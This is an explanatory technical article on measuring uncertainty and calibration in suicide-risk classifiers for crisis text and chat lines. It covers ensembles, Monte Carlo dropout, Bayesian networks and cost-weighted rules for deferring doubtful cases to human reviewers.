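# Using Model Uncertainty to Send Unreliable Automated Risk Assessments to Human Reviewers in Crisis Services

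## Crisis services, automated risk scores and the option to defer

Crisis lines let people in acute distress call, text or message a trained responder for immediate support. These services can receive more messages than their staff can answer at once, and some use a risk classifier to estimate which of the waiting people are in most danger. A risk classifier is a model that reads a message or conversation and outputs a score or category for the person's risk of suicide or serious harm. Because these models make mistakes, one proposed safeguard is to measure how uncertain the model is about each case and defer the doubtful ones, which means handing them to a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's output. How well this works depends on how reliably the uncertainty measure identifies the model's errors, especially those in which a person at high risk receives a low score.

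### How a text or chat service works

*Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) defines crisis lines as nonprofit services mandated to address acute mental health concerns live by text, chat or phone. Responders range from university students to trained therapists, and services may use paid staff, volunteers or both.

In the United States the national service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. The Government Accountability Office's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes how chats and texts reach a counsellor. A person who opens a chat first fills in a short survey, which asks for their zip code and whether they are having thoughts of suicide. The chat then goes to a central portal, where any available counsellor in the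 person's state can pick it up. Texts take much the same route, but with the area code in place of the zip code. If nobody answers within five minutes, the contact passes to a national pool of backup counsellors. The counsellor who takes it can refer the person to local services or, if needed, call the emergency services. In September 2025 conversations averaged 53 minutes by text and 30 by chat, against 14 by phone, partly because people pause for longer between messages. Some counsellors handle more than one chat or text conversation at a time.

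The decision to call for emergency help usually involves more than one person. In *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) studied Sahar, an Israeli chat service with about 400 volunteers whom mental health professionals train and supervise. When a volunteer believes that someone may attempt suicide within hours or days, the volunteer consults an on-call supervisor, a licensed professional, during the chat. If both agree to escalate, the police or the country's online child protection bureau becomes involved immediately. The data included 3,309 chats with people at some risk of suicide, 312 of which ended in escalation.

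Crisis services use automated triage because people often have to wait in a queue for help. According to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023), the old Lifeline responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020. Many platforms also answer messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message can sit behind less urgent ones. Using a classifier to move the urgent message forward doesn't shorten the queue, but it shifts the wait to people with less urgent messages. After Crisis Text Line introduced such a model, the median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3. Previously, a quarter of them had waited 35 minutes or more.

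The Lifeline's capacity has grown considerably since 2020, and much of the growth came before the new number launched. In June 2022, the month before the launch, counsellors answered 96% of texts and 72% of chats (988 Lifeline, 2022). The shares fell to 82% of texts and 70% of chats in July 2024, when advertising and changes to the system brought in a surge of messages. By September 2025, the last month in the GAO tables, they had risen to 95% of texts and 77% of chats. Some chats go unanswered because people change their minds or lose their connection, rather than because there are too few staff. Still, 21,344 of the 92,936 chats in September 2025 ended before a counsellor answered, and the average wait was about nine minutes for a text and nearly five for a chat.

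Demand has also kept growing. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats together have often approached or exceeded 700,000 a month since late 2025, more than double the number before the launch. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) cites a federal survey in which 71% of responding centres reported staffing challenges. The argument for triage has changed since 2020, when most chats went unanswered and a ranking would have determined who got any help at all. For texts at least, a ranking now mainly affects whether someone waits one minute or nine, though during a surge it could again determine who gets help.

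Nobody knows how many services use such models. Crawford and colleagues are screening 3,380 publications to find out what crisis lines use AI for, and they expect results by winter 2027.

### What a risk score measures

A risk classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which its builders intend as the probability that the case belongs in the high-risk category. The service chooses a threshold and flags cases that score above it, for instance by moving them to the front of the queue. It clears cases that score below the threshold, which in a crisis service usually means that they keep their place in the queue until a human sees them.

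Developers train the classifier on labelled past messages, and the meaning of its score depends on where the labels came from. They often come from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured set of questions that many clinicians and researchers regard as the gold standard for assessing suicide risk. The scale grades suicidal thinking in five steps: a wish to be dead; general thoughts of killing oneself; thoughts of a method without any intention to act; some intention to act without a specific plan; and a specific plan with the intention to carry it out. Separate questions cover behaviour, such as earlier attempts and preparations. A specific plan in someone who has attempted suicide before indicates a much higher risk in the near term. A clinician can ask another question when an answer is unclear, but an annotator applying the scale to a finished transcript has to guess or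 leave the point open.

Other labels come from the responders themselves, who tick boxes for the main issues during or after a conversation. Sahar's volunteers do so in real time. To check the volunteers' labels, Levi-Belz and colleagues asked three clinical psychologists to sort 600 chats without seeing those labels. The sample contained 200 chats from each of the volunteers' categories: no suicidal risk, general risk and imminent risk. Cohen's kappa between the psychologists and the volunteers was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three groups of equal size, that corresponds to the same category in about 82% of chats, which is respectable for a judgement of this kind. However, a classifier that reproduced the volunteers' labels perfectly would still disagree with the psychologists on nearly one chat in five.

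Neither kind of label records what happened to the person afterwards. At Sahar, "imminent risk" means that a volunteer and a supervisor decided to escalate. If the police then arrived in time, the escalation may have prevented the predicted outcome. The strongest signal in the researchers' model was language about a specific plan and the intention to act. Volunteers look for the same language when they decide whether to escalate, so the model partly learned the service's own practice. Crisis centres generally lack data on how people fare after the contact, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, and most developers could not use deaths as labels.

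Deaths are also far rarer than expressions of risk. According to the GAO report, an estimated 14.3 million US adults and 2.6 million adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and just over 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. That is roughly 340 people with serious thoughts of suicide for each death. A high score from a model trained on labels of expressed risk is therefore a reason to talk to the person soon, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will die.

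### Counting the errors

A false negative is a high-risk case that the classifier clears, and a false positive is a lower-risk case that it flags. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of high-risk cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of lower-risk cases that it clears. Neither measure accounts for prevalence, the share of all cases that are high-risk, but in crisis work prevalence largely determines how likely a flagged case is to be high-risk.

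The share of flags that are correct depends strongly on how common crises are among the messages a classifier screens. Swaminathan and colleagues tested a classifier on patients' messages to a US telehealth provider in October 2022. A keyword filter first removed most of the messages, and of the 9,795 that remained, 529 (5.4%) were real crises. On these filtered messages, the model had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.97, and about two flags in three were correct. Among all 102,471 messages, however, only 0.55% were crises. If a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity had screened them all without a filter, then in every 10,000 messages it would have flagged about 53 of the 55 crises and 298 of the 9,945 harmless messages. Only about one flag in seven would have been correct.

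Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of non-high-risk cases that are wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen high-risk case scores higher than a randomly chosen case that is not high-risk. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a respectable AUC can still be almost useless at a given threshold. On an earlier test set of 481 messages, the telehealth model had an AUC of 0.82, but at the threshold its builders had picked, it reached a sensitivity of 0.99 only by flagging around nine in ten messages. The model for Sahar's chats had an AUC of 0.69 and a sensitivity of 49%, so it missed about half of the chats that staff had escalated.

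### Score, uncertainty and cost

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to be at high risk, and the uncertainty about that score is how far off the estimate could be. A low score can therefore be uncertain. Even a confident score may be unsafe to act on, because how serious an error would be depends on what happens to the person if the service acts on a mistaken score, and that cannot be determined from the text of the message.

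A risk score of 0.05 is about as reliable as such estimates get if the training data held thousands of similar messages and one in twenty came from someone at high risk. If the message uses slang that hardly occurs in the training data, the same score may be little better than a guess. Even a reliable 0.05 may be too high to ignore, because about one in twenty people with that score would be at high risk, and missing one of them can end in a death.

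Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from ambiguous text and disputed labels, and more training data would not remove it. For example, "I can't do this any more" may be about a job or about suicide, and two careful, experienced responders can label it differently. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, arises when the model was trained on too little similar text, so more data would help. Developers commonly estimate model uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same task (a deep ensemble), or of one network run several times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

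Suppose that five such networks each score one message at 0.5, and score another at 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. Both messages average 0.5, but the first set of scores suggests that the text is ambiguous, and the second that the networks have no firm basis for a score. A reviewer may have to write back to the sender to clarify the ambiguous message, but one who knows the slang in the unfamiliar message can assess it quickly.

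When a crisis service defers uncertain cases to human reviewers, its coverage is the share of cases it handles on the model's output alone. Its review rate is the share it sends to reviewers, so the two add up to one. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases handled without review. The usual hope is that selective risk falls as the review rate rises, because the service sends the model's likely mistakes to reviewers first.

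The name "selective risk" is misleading in this setting because the measure counts a false alarm and a missed emergency as one error each. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 20 are high-risk. The rule defers 200, including 10 of the high-risk ones, so coverage is 80%. Among the other 800, the model correctly flags 6 high-risk conversations, wrongly clears the other 4, and raises 12 false alarms. Those 16 errors give a selective risk of 2%, which looks low, but a fifth of all the people at high risk have gone back into the ordinary queue. Removing every false alarm would lower selective risk to 0.5% and leave those four people in that queue.

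Those four are confident misses, meaning high-risk cases to which the model gives a low score with low uncertainty, so an uncertainty threshold does not defer them. Raising the review rate may eventually reach them, but it reaches them last because their estimated uncertainty is among the lowest.

### Chow's rule, and what changes when a miss costs more

The standard account of when to defer comes from papers published in 1957 and 1970 by C. K. Chow, who worked on the machine reading of printed characters. Suppose a correct decision carries no penalty, a wrong one a penalty of 1 and a deferral a penalty of d. If the most likely category has probability q, acting on it has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so deferral is better whenever 1 − q is greater than d. With two categories, the scores to defer form a band centred on 0.5. If d is 0.3, the service should defer every score between 0.3 and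 0.7 and act on the rest. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same review rate.

For printed characters it is reasonable to give every error the same cost. For crisis messages it is not. Let a missed high-risk case cost 50, a false alarm 1 and a human review 0.5, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. These numbers are only illustrative, but the method works for any others. If p is the probability that the case is high-risk, the expected costs are:

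- clear the case: 50p
- flag the case: 1 − p
- send it to review: 0.5

Review has a lower expected loss than clearing when 50p is greater than 0.5, or p is above 0.01. It has a lower expected loss than flagging when 1 − p is greater than 0.5, or p is below 0.5. The service should therefore review cases with p between 0.01 and 0.5, clear those below 0.01 and flag those above 0.5. The table compares this range with the equal-loss band from 0.3 to 0.7.

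| Score p | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest action | Action under the 0.3–0.7 band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.5 | clear | clear |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | review | clear |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.5 | review | clear |
| 0.40 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.5 | review | review |
| 0.60 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.5 | flag | review |
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.5 | flag | flag |

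The centred band fails mainly on the case at 0.05. Because this score is far from 0.5, the equal-cost rule clears the case without review, at five times the expected cost of reviewing it. Of 100 such cases, about five would be high-risk. Clearing all 100 would have an expected cost of 250 on this scale, compared with 95 for flagging them and 50 for reviewing them. The centred band also sends cases at 0.60 to reviewers, although flagging them immediately would have a lower expected cost.

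This is because clearing and flagging no longer carry equal expected harm at 0.5. Without the option of review, a service would be indifferent between them when 50p = 1 − p, or p = 1/51, just under 0.02. The review band surrounds that point. Defining uncertain cases as those with scores near 0.5 implies that a missed emergency and a false alarm are equally bad, whether or not the designers intended it.

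Clinicians and data scientists chose a very low threshold for the telehealth system, which sent every message scoring above 0.01 to a crisis specialist. This threshold is at the lower edge of the band in the example and implies that one miss is as bad as a hundred unnecessary reviews.

The fixed penalty of 0.5 for a review is the weakest part of the example. A counsellor who is checking a deferred conversation is not answering another one, so when the queue is long, people who may be at risk wait longer. If the penalty rises to 0.9 during a busy hour, the band of deferred scores shrinks to between 0.018 and 0.1. Above a penalty of about 0.98 the band disappears, and the service does better to clear or flag every case on the model's score. Reviewers also make mistakes, which makes a review less valuable. A threshold that suits a quiet night may therefore be wrong on the evening after an advertising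 campaign, even if the model and the messages have not changed.

Chow's rule also depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 15% of the cases with a score of 0.005 are in fact high-risk, the service will wrongly clear those high-risk cases because their scores indicate low risk.

The unequal-cost rule also differs from a threshold on model uncertainty, though both are meant to send doubtful cases to people. The expected costs depend only on the average probability, so they are the same whether five networks all output 0.05 or their outputs scatter around that average. If every network scores a message at 0.05, there is almost no model uncertainty, so a threshold on the spread of the scores would clear the message, while the unequal-cost rule would send it to review. If the scores scatter widely around an average of 0.8, the threshold would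 send the message to review, while the unequal-cost rule would flag it immediately.

If a person at high risk writes a message that every network scores at 0.002, both rules clear it. To find that person, a service needs information from outside the score, such as the answer to a direct question about suicidal thoughts asked before the chat begins, or a human review of a random sample of conversations the model cleared.

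## Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout: a referral experiment on clinical transcripts

A threshold on model uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty tends to be higher for cases the model gets wrong. Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, tested this on transcripts of people describing a picture, about half of them from people with Alzheimer's disease. They compared three standard ways of getting a spread of scores from neural networks and measured how accurate the models became after deferring their most uncertain cases. The task was diagnosis rather than crisis assessment, but a developer would apply the same methods to a risk classifier.

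### From one text to many scores

An ordinary neural network gives the same text the same score every time because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about as well but would score some texts differently. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian networks sample those alternatives in different ways.

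To build a deep ensemble, the developer trains the same network design on the same data several times. Each run starts from different random weights and takes the examples in a different random order, so it reaches a different solution. Every network then scores the new text, and the prediction is the average of their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, with five networks as the default. They trained each network on all the data. Resampling the data for each network is a common way to make ensembles more diverse, but it leaves each one with only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made their results worse. Most of the benefit came from the first few networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate was 22.2% with one network,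 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout sets a random share of the network's units to zero at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The same text then passes through the network many times, each time with different units at zero, so the scores vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. This works on any existing network that was trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani also suggested passing uncertain inputs to a person, for example in a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

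In a Bayesian network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, usually a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced the training algorithm that Popat and Ive used, Bayes by Backprop. At each step the algorithm draws a random number ε for every weight, sets the weight to μ + σε and checks how well the resulting network fits the training labels. It then adjusts μ and σ to reduce the quantity

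KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log P(labels | texts, weights)]

Here q is the learned distribution of the weights, and the expectation E is an average over weights drawn from q, which is higher when those weights predict the labels well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior, the distribution the developer chose before training. After training, σ is small for weights that the data determine closely and remains large for the others. To score a text, the software repeatedly draws a new set of weights and runs the network with it.

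| Method | Training | Storage | Scoring one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M runs | M networks | M passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one ordinary run | one network | one pass per sample |
| Bayesian network | one slower, less stable run | up to twice the parameters | one pass per sample |

Dropout takes the least computation of these methods to train, but not necessarily to run. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for binary classifiers, used 200 dropout passes per case and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. Even 50 passes take ten times the computation of a five-network ensemble, although they can run in parallel.

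Bayesian networks are the hardest to train. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that Bayes by Backprop doesn't scale to large models because training fails to converge. Popat and Ive avoided much of the difficulty by making only the last layer of their network Bayesian. They drew 1,000 samples per text, but because the earlier layers are fixed, a program can run those layers once per text and repeat only the last one for each sample.

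### Measuring how far the scores differ

A deferral rule needs a single number for each case, and there are several ways to compute one from a set of scores. Suppose that M networks, or M passes through one network, give a case the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and that their average is p̄. The usual measures build on entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

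Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. Popat and Ive used four measures:

- predictive entropy: h(p̄), the entropy of the average score
- expected entropy: [h(p₁) + … + h(p_M)] / M, the average of the individual entropies
- mutual information: predictive entropy minus expected entropy
- variation ratio: the share of members that don't vote for the most common category

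Predictive entropy is therefore the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. Valdenegro-Toro treats predictive entropy as total uncertainty, expected entropy as data uncertainty and mutual information as model uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty in each network's own prediction, which can remain even when the networks agree. Mutual information is the uncertainty added by not knowing which network is right.

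Two ensembles of five can have the same average score, 0.5, but different mutual information. If every member outputs 0.5, the predictive entropy and the expected entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If the members output 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but h(0.1) and h(0.9) are both 0.469, so the expected entropy is (4 × 0.469 + 1) / 5, or about 0.58. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.42 bits. The table also includes two ensembles with a lower average.

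| Scores of the five members | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |

The variation ratio is the crudest of the four measures. In the last row, one member scores the case far higher than the others do, but all five scores are below 0.5, so the vote is unanimous and the ratio is 0. With five members and two categories, the ratio can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, which leaves many cases tied.

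Predictive entropy depends only on the average score, and it falls as that average moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Deferring the cases with the highest predictive entropy therefore means deferring those whose average scores are closest to 0.5. This is Chow's rule with equal costs, so it has the same weakness with low-scoring cases, and a single network could apply it without an ensemble.

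Mutual information does use the spread, but it can't exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy is never negative. For a case whose scores average 0.01, this limits mutual information to 0.08 bits, however much the members disagree, so any threshold above 0.08 sends none of these cases to a reviewer. This is a serious drawback for a crisis service, since a missed emergency is by definition a case with a low score. One remedy would be a separate, lower threshold for low-scoring cases.

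### Seven models and 474 transcripts

The transcripts come from DementiaBank's Pitt corpus. Each records a person describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a busy household scene from a standard language test. Clinicians can look for signs of dementia in the description, such as a narrow vocabulary or trouble getting to the point. Popat and Ive excluded people with mild cognitive impairment and dementias other than Alzheimer's, leaving 474 transcripts from 256 people, averaging 109 words each. People with Alzheimer's disease produced 255 of the transcripts, and healthy people produced the other 219.

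The study used two kinds of network, a recurrent network and a transformer called RoBERTa. The recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and learned the task almost from scratch. Transformers such as RoBERTa can relate any word in a text to any other, and RoBERTa's developers had already trained it on a large amount of unlabelled text. One version of RoBERTa received the whole transcript, and another scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. Popat and Ive combined these networks with the three methods to make seven models, with five or ten members in each ensemble. The table lists six of the models. The seventh, an ensemble of Bayesian recurrent networks, reached 74.9%.

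| Network | One network | Dropout | Bayesian | Ensemble | Range among ensemble members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 68.3% | 67.5% | 72.4% | 74.3% | 64.1–71.7% |
| RoBERTa, whole text | 82.2% | 80.4% | – | 82.9% | 79.3–84.2% |
| RoBERTa, by sentence | 74.8% | – | – | 78.7% | 73.0–76.6% |

Averaging helps most with cases near the decision boundary. Suppose a network's score for one transcript could fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the random seed that sets its starting weights. A third of such networks would put the transcript on the healthy side of 0.5, while the average of many would be close to 0.55. In the study, ensembles gained most where their members differed most. The recurrent ensemble was 6 points more accurate than its average member and also beat its best one. The ensemble of whole-text RoBERTa networks gained only 0.7 points and did worse than its best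 member.

In three of the four ensembles, the members disagreed about the diagnosis on more than 40% of the transcripts. With only a few hundred short texts, many solutions fit about equally well and each seed leads to a different one, so predictions with scores near 0.5 easily flip. The figure sounds worse than it is, because a transcript counts as a disagreement even if only one member differs from the rest. If each of ten networks departed from the majority on a random 5% of transcripts, at least one would do so on about 40% of them. Still, a service that runs one network never sees this variation. Retraining the network on the same data with a new seed could change which people it flags.

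Dropout slightly reduced accuracy. Popat and Ive attribute this mainly to the low dropout rates, 0.1 in RoBERTa and 0.2 in the recurrent network. When only one unit in ten is set to zero, the passes produce similar scores, so averaging them corrects few errors. The passes are also all variations on one learned solution, whereas the members of an ensemble have learned different ones. Each pass also loses the part of what the network learned that the dropped units carried. A higher rate would spread the scores more, but it hurt performance in the recurrent network.

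Valdenegro-Toro describes a toy curve-fitting comparison that points to another weakness of Monte Carlo dropout. Model uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows. The ensemble's uncertainty clearly did, while that of Monte Carlo dropout hardly changed.

A crisis service would want to know how many diagnoses a model misses and how many false alarms it raises, as well as its accuracy. Whole-text RoBERTa with dropout had the highest sensitivity of all the models, 92.9%, against 86.7% for the ensemble, but its precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) was lower, at 76.0% against 82.5%. Over 474 transcripts, these rates correspond to about 18 missed diagnoses and 75 false alarms with dropout, and 34 missed diagnoses and 47 false alarms with the ensemble. If a miss has a weight of 50 and a false alarm a weight of 1, as in the earlier example, the dropout model does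 far better despite its lower accuracy, with a weighted total of 975 against about 1,750.

That isn't evidence that dropout is better at telling the two groups apart. The two models had almost the same AUC, 0.915 and 0.914, so they ranked the transcripts about equally well. The dropout model put more of them above 0.5, and lowering the ensemble's threshold would probably have given a similar result.

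The differences between the RoBERTa models are also small for a dataset of this size. An accuracy of 82% on 474 cases has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and more after accounting for several transcripts coming from the same person. The gap between dropout and the ensemble is 12 transcripts. Changing the seed alone moved the accuracy of single RoBERTa networks by up to 5 points.

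### Deferring the most uncertain transcripts

To test deferral, Popat and Ive sorted the transcripts by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain share and measured the model's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for different shares gives a referral curve, which plots accuracy against the review rate. They assumed that the human reviewer is always right, but dropped this assumption in a second experiment in which annotators disagreed. They also left the reviewer's answers out of the accuracy figure, because including them would have raised it even if transcripts were deferred at random.

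The baseline for each curve is random deferral, which should leave accuracy on the remaining transcripts roughly level. The upper limit is a rule that defers the model's errors first, which requires knowing the correct labels. All four uncertainty measures did clearly better than random deferral.

The ensemble of whole-text RoBERTa networks gave the best results. Deferring 10% of the transcripts raised accuracy by more than 3 points. Accuracy passed the earlier record on this corpus, 88.1%, with under 20% of transcripts deferred, or about 15% according to Popat and Ive's conclusion. However, the record covered all cases in a fuller version of the dataset, and the new figure leaves out the cases the model was least certain about. The comparison shows that the uncertainty measure found errors, but not that the model became better at diagnosis.

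The accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewer received. At 82.9% accuracy, the ensemble made about 81 errors on the 474 transcripts. Deferring 15% sent 71 transcripts to the reviewer. If accuracy on the remaining 403 was 88.1%, about 48 of the errors were among them and the other 33 went to the reviewer. Review efficiency, the share of deferred cases that the model would have got wrong, was therefore about 46%. Random deferral would have given 17%. Perfect sorting would have sent 71 errors to the reviewer and left about 10.

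| Rule, with 71 transcripts deferred | Errors sent to the reviewer | Errors left with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 69 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 33 | 48 |
| Perfect sorting | 71 | 10 |

By this estimate, the uncertainty measure found errors nearly three times as efficiently as chance, but about six in ten errors still went through without review. Even with more than half of the transcripts deferred, accuracy was around 95% on the rest, which were the cases the model was most certain about. The variation ratio didn't reach that accuracy, probably because it can't sort cases any further once all the members agree.

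These results probably overstate how well uncertainty-based deferral would work as a safeguard in a crisis service. People with the condition produced 54% of the transcripts, so a band of scores around 0.5 falls in the middle of the data. In the telehealth study described earlier, only 5.4% of the messages were crises even after filtering. When high-risk cases are that rare, a calibrated model gives most messages a score near zero. Referral based on predictive entropy then sends reviewers mainly the higher-scoring messages, which the service might have flagged anyway. The referral curves also don't show how many of the remaining errors were missed diagnoses and how many were false alarms.

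Popat and Ive had no shifted data either. Every transcript described the same picture, and the test transcripts came from the same corpus as the training ones. In the original ensemble paper, by contrast, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensembles became much more uncertain, while dropout still confidently classified some letters as digits. But the ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. They could similarly agree that a message from someone in danger is harmless if it closely resembles harmless messages in the training data. The comment moderation benchmark discussed below compares these methods on shifted text.

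### Whether ensembles are worth their cost with large pretrained models

The case for an ensemble was strong with the recurrent network and much weaker with whole-text RoBERTa. The RoBERTa members may have less room to differ because they all start from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since sentence-level RoBERTa started from the same weights and gained 3.9 points. An ensemble also has fewer errors to correct when the single network is already accurate.

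For a classifier of RoBERTa's size, the extra computation isn't much of an objection, because scoring a message five times takes very little time compared with a text conversation that lasts 53 minutes on average. But for models with billions of parameters, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* that even four copies are often impractical, because training computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of copies.

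Their alternative splits each of the model's weight matrices into a set of directions and a set of strengths, which determine how much each direction counts. All members of the ensemble use the same directions, but each learns its own strengths, which adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. In tests on images and on two text benchmarks, this performed about as well as a full ensemble. It requires less memory and training, but each member still has to process the text.

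Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reduces the computation needed for training in a different way, by using copies of one network saved at different points during a single training run. The model abstains if the prediction for a case keeps changing between the saved copies. This method matched or beat the best existing methods for deciding when to abstain, without training an ensemble, but the experiments covered images, regression and time series, not crisis messages.

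Ensembles slightly outperform dropout in direct comparisons on pretrained text models. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested several methods on BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, by classifying sentences as positive or negative. The ensemble did best overall but needed about three times the computing resources of a single model. Dropout came close in accuracy but was worse at recognizing unfamiliar text. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for these methods, reports 93% accuracy for a BERT ensemble and 92.55% with dropout.

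To save computation, however, both papers used a reduced ensemble, with three small classifiers on top of one shared BERT model, so the results don't show what three separately trained models would have achieved. Sharing the model could also make deferral less reliable. If BERT represents an unfamiliar slang expression as something harmless, all three classifiers work from the same mistake and may well agree on a low score.

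The closest recent evidence to a clinical risk score is less favourable to ensembles. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model trained on biomedical text to predict outcomes from hospital notes, such as death within 30 days. Their ensemble also consisted of several small classifiers on one shared model. They measured selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. For death within 30 days, it was 0.020 with the ensemble and 0.024 with dropout. A baseline with several classifiers on one model, trained with an ordinary objective, also scored 0.024.

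Changing the baseline's training objective brought the figure down to 0.009. The new objective, called CURA, penalizes the classifiers for being confident about training cases they get wrong. It also pulls each patient's estimate towards the rate of deaths among patients with similar notes. The new objective may have helped much more than averaging because averaging can cancel errors that differ between members but can't correct an error they all share. Wang and colleagues also report that the new objective reduced confident misses, which they call false reassurance.

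Ensembles don't always estimate uncertainty better than dropout, even when their predictions are more accurate. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an engineering study of car bumpers, a ten-network ensemble predicted more accurately than a network with dropout but underestimated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two. The dropout network gave reliable uncertainty estimates and took a tenth of the computation to train. It learned its dropout rates from the data, whereas Popat and Ive's models used a fixed rate of 0.1. The result concerns physical simulations and may not carry over to text, but it suggests that the fixed rate put dropout at a disadvantage in the DementiaBank experiment.

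A developer should also compare an ensemble with a single larger network. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the larger network sometimes gives the same benefits. Training five networks is still a sensible default for a small risk classifier, because it is simple and shows how much the scores depend on chance. For a large pretrained model, the evidence so far favors working on the training objective over training extra copies.

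## Calibrated probabilities: the krisenchat and Shout text lines

Ensembles and dropout affect which cases look doubtful. A service that sets its thresholds by weighing the consequences of each decision also needs well-calibrated scores. Developers can often improve calibration after training, without changing the network.

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of a classifier for krisenchat, a German chat service for young people. In *DeepHelp*, Cahn (2021) proposed using calibrated probabilities to find conversations on the British text line Shout in which the volunteer hadn't asked enough about suicide.

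### Measuring calibration

To check a risk classifier's calibration, a developer sorts the test cases into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that were high-risk. A reliability diagram plots these two numbers against each other. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 cases, 94 of them high-risk.

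| Score | Cases | Average score | High-risk cases | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 800 | 0.005 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.8–1 | 30 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the sum of the last column, 0.038. Many papers calculate it by comparing the model's accuracy with its confidence in its chosen category, which is the larger of p and 1 − p when there are two categories.

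The observed risk in the bottom bin is four times the score, even though this bin has the smallest gap and its point would seem to lie on the diagonal of a reliability diagram. Suppose that all 800 cases score close to 0.005, and that a missed high-risk case costs 50 and a review 0.5, as in the earlier example. The service would clear all 800 at an expected cost of 200. But 16 of them are high-risk, so the actual cost would be 800, twice the cost of reviewing everyone.

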